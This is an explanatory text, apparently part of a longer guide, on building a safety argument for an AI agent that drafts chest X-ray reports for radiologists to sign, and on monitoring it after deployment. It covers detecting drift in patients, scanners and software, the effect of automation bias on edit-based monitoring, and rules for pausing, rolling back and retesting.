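A safety argument is an explanation of why a system is safe enough for one particular use. It divides that conclusion into claims and lists the evidence that would support each claim and the result that would defeat it. Engineers use this method for aircraft and railways.

The agent here is limited to drafting reports on chest X-rays of adult outpatients who can stand. A radiologist reads every image and signs every report. The overall claim is that, within a margin the hospital sets in advance, radiologists who work this way do not miss important findings or report false ones more often than radiologists who write their own reports.

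| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The law permits this use | An authorisation that covers drafting these reports, or ethics approval and any regulatory permission needed for a study | The maker has only a breakthrough designation, or only clearances for the separate tools |
| The draft depends on this patient's X-ray | Image-swap and failed-upload tests on the hospital's own films | The agent writes findings when no image arrived, or responds to a swapped image without regard to the disease in it |
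| The language model reports tool findings correctly | Runs with perfect tool outputs, and runs with planted errors | The draft changes a side or size, or hides a conflict between tools, more often than the agreed limit |
| The drafts are accurate for these patients | A silent run, with a sound reference standard for flagged patients and a random sample of the rest | For any critical finding, the plausible range for sensitivity extends below the agreed limit |
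| Radiologists catch enough of the remaining errors | A reader study that includes real errors from the silent run and allows only the usual reading time | Radiologists overlook too many findings that the draft omits, or accept too many false ones |
| Patients are no worse off | A randomised comparison of signed reports, with follow-up | The results cannot rule out an increase in missed or false findings beyond the margin |
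| The software in use is the software that passed | Version records, a contract that bars unannounced changes, and monitoring after launch | Any part changes without the tests that the change plan requires |

Every claim has to hold. An accurate agent still needs authorisation, and a careful radiologist cannot make up for an agent that invents reports when an upload fails. When their status was last reported, the three products with breakthrough designations met the first claim in the United States only inside a research study.

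The hospital can calculate how many omissions radiologists have to catch. Suppose 400 patients have an important finding, and radiologists working alone miss 5% of these, or 20. The agent's drafts include the finding for 90% of the patients, and radiologists then miss only 1%. If they miss a share $x$ of the findings that the draft omits, the drafts do no harm overall as long as

$$0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.10x \le 0.05, \quad\text{that is, when } x \le 41\%.$$

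If radiologists overlook 60% of the omitted findings, the number of missed patients rises from 20 to about 28, even though the agent is right about most patients and a doctor signs every report. The reader study should use omissions from the silent run, because findings the agent misses may also be hard for people to see. If radiologists overlooked 30 of 100 such findings, the plausible range for the true rate would be about 22% to 40%, which is just within the limit.

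A common objection to safety arguments is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. The hospital can reduce that risk by stating which results would defeat the argument before it collects any data, and by paying somebody outside the project to look for a claim that fails.

The evidence would support the agent only within these limits:

- The harness accepts only standing, back-to-front X-rays of adults, from machines included in the tests. Portable films and children's films go through ordinary reporting.
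- The radiologist must open the X-ray before signing, and the hospital does not shorten the time allowed for each report on the strength of the drafts.
- Nobody sends an unsigned draft to the treating doctor or the patient, and nobody treats the absence of a finding in the draft as reassurance.
- The agent includes a measurement only if a tool produced it and the radiologist can see the measurement drawn on the image.
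- If an image is missing, a required tool fails or two tools disagree about a critical finding, the agent produces no draft and tells the radiologist why.

A hospital that later wants the agent to draft reports on portable films from intensive care has to go through the table again. Those patients are sicker, many have tubes and lines, and a late or wrong report can harm them within minutes.

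## Watching for changes in patients, scanners and software after deployment

A safety argument rests on tests that a hospital ran at one time, on the patients, scanners and software it had then. Any of these can change later, and an agent that has become less accurate will still produce fluent reports. A change that alters performance is called drift. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which covers AI for tissue slides, cites a study in which performance declined in 91% of 128 pairings of models and data sets from several fields. It cautions that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will decline.

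### Four kinds of change

A disease may become more or less common among the patients a hospital scans, for instance because family doctors start referring people without symptoms. Images of similar patients may look different because the hospital buys a new scanner or changes its settings. The same image may also come to suggest a different diagnosis, as in early 2020, when hazy patches in both lungs became much more likely to mean COVID-19. Finally, the software itself may change.

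A detector has one version number, but an agent has several parts, and changing only the language model, a tool, a prompt or a guideline source can alter its results.

An update to a single tool can have a large effect. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive laboratory test. The new version ranked people slightly better (AUC 0.78 versus 0.76), but it also generally gave higher scores, so the old threshold no longer suited it.

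| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged for a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

An agent that called this detector and kept the threshold at 0.217 would send 570 more people for testing and find 17 more cases, or about 34 extra tests for each extra case. A screening programme might accept that trade-off, but here nobody would have chosen it. Codlin and colleagues note that developers give little guidance on adjusting to a new version.

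Giving an agent a new guideline may change its answers less than the hospital expects. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 language models the text of revised medical recommendations. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its answers but fully applied it in only 58.5%. The gap was 20.1 percentage points even for the strongest model. An agent could therefore cite the new guideline while still partly following the old one. Its training may also favour the old guideline, since *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models answer questions about newer guidelines less accurately than questions about older ones.

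There is less evidence about the effects of replacing the language model. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested successive models on about 20 cases each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with the right diagnosis in 10 of 19 cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 12 of 20. However, the newer model abandoned a right diagnosis along the way in five cases, compared with three for the older one. These samples are too small to show which version is safer, and a hospital that tested an update on 20 cases would have the same problem.

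### When the disease becomes rarer

Take the system from the 1,000-patient table, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. When 10% of patients have the disease, half of its flags are right. Suppose the frequency falls to 2%. Of 1,000 patients, 20 now have the disease, and the system flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 healthy patients:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{18}{18 + 98} = 15.5\%$$

The odds correction applied earlier to the pneumonia classifier gives the same figure without a new table. The odds that a patient has the disease before the scan were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 49. The odds that a flag is right were 1 to 1, and they change by the same factor:

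$$1 \times \frac{1/49}{1/9} = \frac{9}{49}, \qquad \frac{9}{9 + 49} = 15.5\%$$

The software works exactly as before, but a doctor who learned to trust its flags when half of them were right would now be wrong to trust them. A clear result is slightly more reassuring than it was, because the share of cleared patients who are healthy has risen from 98.8% to 99.8%.

The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption fails if the mix of mild and severe cases changes too, as it often will when a hospital starts to scan people without symptoms. Suppose the system detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. If 80% of the diseased patients are severe cases, its sensitivity is

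$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.70 = 90\%.$$

If only 20% of cases are severe, sensitivity falls to 75%. At a disease frequency of 2%, the system flags 15 of the 20 diseased patients, and its positive predictive value is 15 of 113, or 13.3%. The corrected figure of 15.5% is close to this, but the correction does not show that the system now misses five of the 20 patients instead of two.

Published results for one detector of unexpected blood clots in the lungs vary similarly. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software* cites sensitivities of 82.5%, 95.5% and 90.7% in groups where 1.3%, 2.2% and 4.0% of patients had a clot. The group with the lowest sensitivity had only about 40 clots, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a hospital cannot assume that a sensitivity measured elsewhere, or on last year's patients, applies to its current patients.

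### Drift behind a stable score

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took before and after COVID-19 arrived. The average AUC of a classifier for 14 abnormalities hardly changed during the first wave, even though a new disease had appeared in the images. A separate program that compared the images and the classifier's outputs with earlier ones detected the change, though with a delay.

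An average over 14 abnormalities can hide a decline in one of them. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, overall scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual abnormalities were more sensitive. A stable average may also mean that accuracy has not fallen, because some changes in the data do no harm. An alarm that the data have changed is therefore a reason to measure accuracy again, but does not by itself show that the agent has become worse.

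For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 London sites over the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds based on mammograms from about eight years earlier. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but at the two screening services involved, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. This serious problem did not show up in the AUC because the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

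The team reset the thresholds after about two weeks, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first human reader, who recalled 4.7% of women at both services in this period, so one service still missed it, at 5.3 points above the reader. New equipment was probably one cause. In the older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the patients and human readers, but they cannot separate these causes with their data.

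A new scanner can also make a system miss more disease. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied the same threshold to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. Sensitivity was 83.8% overall, but 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips one. A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised its sensitivity to 77.1%, still well below the others, and Blum and colleagues think a hospital may have to stop using AI on some machines. The Philips figures rest on only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity with the shared threshold could be anywhere from 48% to 81%.

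The same change can help one model and harm another. *The impact of updated imaging software* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) examined an update to ultrasound machines that measure how stiff a breast lump is. The researchers ran three models on measurements from the old and new software for the same 385 patients. The AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for one model and from 0.87 to 0.93 for another, but fell from 0.89 to 0.85 for the third. If an agent used the first and third models as tools, they might start to disagree more often even though neither model had changed.

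All these studies concern single-purpose models. A limited search found no study that measured drift in a tool-calling imaging agent, though one may exist. Other papers, such as *ReclAIm* (2025) and *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), use agents to monitor other software. Nobody knows how fast agents themselves drift, or whether their faults stay in one tool or spread to the final report. Until someone measures this, a hospital should monitor each part of the agent as well as its final answers.

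### A monitoring routine

No single measurement detects all four kinds of change, so a hospital needs several. The times in the table are rough guides for a busy department.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | Time to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test cases, rerun at every software change | A new model, tool, prompt or guideline that alters answers | Changes in patients and scanners, because the images are old | Hours |
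| Number of runs and of failed runs | Images that stop reaching the agent, and tools that crash | Wrong answers from runs that succeed | A day to a week |
| Input statistics, such as age, scanner model and image brightness | New equipment and new kinds of patient | A changed link between image and diagnosis | Days for a new scanner, weeks or months for a gradual change |
| Share of cases flagged, for each finding and scanner | A threshold that no longer fits, or a change in disease frequency | Changes that cancel each other out | Days to weeks |
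| Abstention rate | Unfamiliar images and missing tool outputs | Confident mistakes | Days to weeks |
| Rate of disagreement between tools | A fault in one tool | Common-mode failures | Days to weeks |
| Doctors' edits | Mistakes that doctors notice | Mistakes that doctors accept | Weeks |
| Random sample with a full reference standard | A fall in accuracy from any cause | Rare mistakes and problems in small groups | Months to years |

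When a hospital reruns its fixed cases, it should check which answers changed, as well as the total score. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a mammography program on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Among 200 cancers that doctors found between screening visits, the old version gave the highest risk score to 90 and the new version to 89, but 23 cancers had moved up to the highest score and 24 had dropped out of it. A radiologist should review every case where the answer got worse, even when equally many got better.

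If an update spoils 1% of the agent's answers, the hospital needs about 300 test cases, not a few dozen, for a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled answer. The hospital also has to keep those cases from the supplier. *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography* describes an ultrasound program whose maker improved it with data that included the study hospital's own. The researchers then tested the updated program on their stored scans, but a good score on those may partly reflect what the program had already learned. Only the 33 nodules from 23 new patients avoided this problem.

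Counting how often a program runs can reveal faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging programs that it built. Weekly runs of one program fell to zero because someone had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, so the images no longer reached it. Another program, which outlines arteries, often failed on scans from a new kind of CT machine. A yearly review traced most of these failures, which had seemed unrelated, to large images and thin slices. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to do the work when the program failed, compared with 19 when it succeeded.

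Failed runs also affect how a hospital should interpret accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, a detector left 13 of 59 scans unprocessed in one period and 6 of 46 in the next. Sensitivity, calculated without these scans, rose from 84.6% to 90.9%. That sensitivity doesn't help patients whose scans the software never processed, and the samples are too small to show that the software improved.

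An agent that reads patients' records needs the same checks on data other than images. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from Clalit Health Services, where a program predicted which patients would need hospital care. Monitoring showed that the values of one blood test had begun to shift, because of a new laboratory test kit. The test had little influence on the predictions, so the change did little harm, but an agent might rely heavily on a value that shifts like this.

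Most of these signals can show that something changed but not what. In the worked example, the fall in disease frequency from 10% to 2% cuts the number of flags from 180 to 116 per 1,000 patients. The hospital could notice this within about 400 patients, because chance alone would rarely take a flag rate of 18% below 14%. But the system would also flag 116 patients if the disease were as common as before and its sensitivity had fallen to 26%. Only a check against a reference standard can distinguish a harmless fall in disease frequency from a system that misses about three-quarters of cases.

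That check is slow because a hospital needs about 85 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If it checks 100 randomly chosen patients a month, finding that many takes eight or nine months when 10% have the disease and three and a half years when 2% do. Checking small groups separately takes longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five points requires 10,000 to 15,000 screening examinations in each group of women. Their 12 sites supplied 9,266 examinations in about eight weeks, so collecting enough from a group that makes up a tenth of the women would take roughly two years.

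A hospital can speed this up by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely, such as cases in which tools disagreed, and weighting the results accordingly. The sample still needs to include some cases that looked entirely normal. For software that reports normal X-rays without a doctor, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software cleared. Hospitals can't rely only on staff to report mistakes, because people rarely report faults in medical devices.

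### Why doctors' edits can mislead

Radiologists' edits to the agent's drafts are the easiest signal to collect, since the reporting system already stores the draft and the signed report. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, accepts the radiologist's final report as a substitute for the truth in continuous monitoring. This works as long as radiologists read each scan as carefully as they would without the software. Once they rely on the agent, the number of edits depends on how carefully they check its drafts as well as on how many mistakes it makes.

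Suppose radiologists sign 1,000 drafts a month, and over a year the agent gets worse while they come to trust it more.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an important mistake | 50 | 100 |
| Share of these that radiologists correct | 80% | 40% |
| Corrections | 40 | 40 |
| Mistakes in signed reports | 10 | 60 |

The number of corrections stays at 40 while six times as many mistakes reach patients. If the agent had not changed, corrections would have fallen to 20, and the hospital might have wrongly concluded that the drafts had improved. Automation bias distorts any measure that compares the agent with a report based on the agent's own draft.

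Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated this kind of monitoring at two groups of British hospitals. Four readers in each group accepted or rejected the output of a chest X-ray program in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the program stayed at about 72% in one group and rose from about 70% to a little over 80% in the other. The readers in the second group were junior doctors who did the task alongside their clinical work, so growing reliance on the program is plausible. But the study had no reference standard, and Luis and colleagues acknowledge that the readers may simply have learned when the program was right. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

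A hospital can correct for the bias by having radiologists read a small random sample of cases before they see the draft. Comparing these independent reports with the drafts shows how often the agent is wrong, and the ordinary reports then show how many of its mistakes radiologists correct.

### Comparing hospitals

A single hospital may see too few patients with a given disease to notice a decline, so pooling data across hospitals helps. The main effort is Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), which published its technical framework in 2026. The registry covers tasks such as finding bleeding in the skull, blood clots in the lungs and misplaced tubes. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, it tracks scanners, protocols and software versions and compares each site with national figures and with similar hospitals. An undated Radiology Business article, *ACR expands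 programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining.

Comparing results across hospitals can help explain a decline as well as reveal it. If a detector gets worse at 40 hospitals in the week of an update, the update is the likely cause. A hospital that sees a decline no others share should first check for changes in its own scanners and patients.

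The registry has the same weakness as doctors' edits because it measures agreement between the software's output and the radiology report, as AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* explains. Agents would also be harder to compare than detectors, because two hospitals with the same agent may use different prompts, tools and guidelines. A registry for agents would have to record each hospital's whole configuration.

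### Pausing, rolling back and retesting

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop limits in advance and planning how to return to the previous version. For an agent that drafts reports, the rules could be as follows.

1. Pause at once after a single serious fault. Examples are a draft for an image that never arrived, findings filed under the wrong patient, or a component whose version nobody approved. The hospital does not need statistics to act on these.

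2. Use two limits for everything else. Crossing the warning limit starts an investigation, and crossing the stop limit pauses the agent. The limits must allow for chance. With 20 signals checked every week and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, staff would face one false alarm a week and soon ignore them. At a rate of 0.27%, there would be about three a year.

3. Pause only the affected cases if the cause is clear. If the flag rate has jumped on one new scanner, the agent can go on drafting reports for the others. If nobody knows the cause, pause it everywhere and return to ordinary reporting.

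4. Roll back the whole configuration together. The tuberculosis detector shows why, since a threshold that suits one version can be badly wrong for another. Rolling back helps only if the software caused the problem, because an older version may cope no better with a new scanner or new patients. It is also impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old language model, so the hospital should check regularly that the previous configuration still runs.

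5. Find the cause before resetting a threshold or retraining a tool. A lower threshold might restore the flag rate after a tool has started to miss disease, and would then hide the fault behind extra false alarms.

6. Retest according to what changed, and restart only when the agent meets the limits that it met at first. If the maker has agreed a change plan with the regulator, the tests must satisfy that too.

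| What changed | Tests before the agent restarts |
|---|---|
| Language model or prompt | Fixed cases, the tests with perfect and planted tool outputs, and a silent run |
| One tool | That tool alone on local images, a new threshold if needed, then fixed cases for the whole agent |
| Guideline source | Questions whose right answer changed, and others whose answer did not |
| Scanner or its settings | A silent run on the new images, with a reference standard |
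| Patients | A new random sample, with sensitivity measured separately for mild and severe disease |

7. Look back at the patients whom the fault may have affected. If a tool began to miss collapsed lungs on 3 March and the hospital noticed on 20 March, radiologists should re-read the X-rays from the days between, starting with those the agent called normal.

The last rule depends on detailed records that are kept long enough to be checked. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that logs the inputs, outputs, time, software version and doctor's response for every run. In the FAMOS study, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers lost one site's input and output data before they could analyse them. A random sample may take months to reveal a fault, so each case's trace should be kept for at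 least as long as the hospital's slowest check takes.
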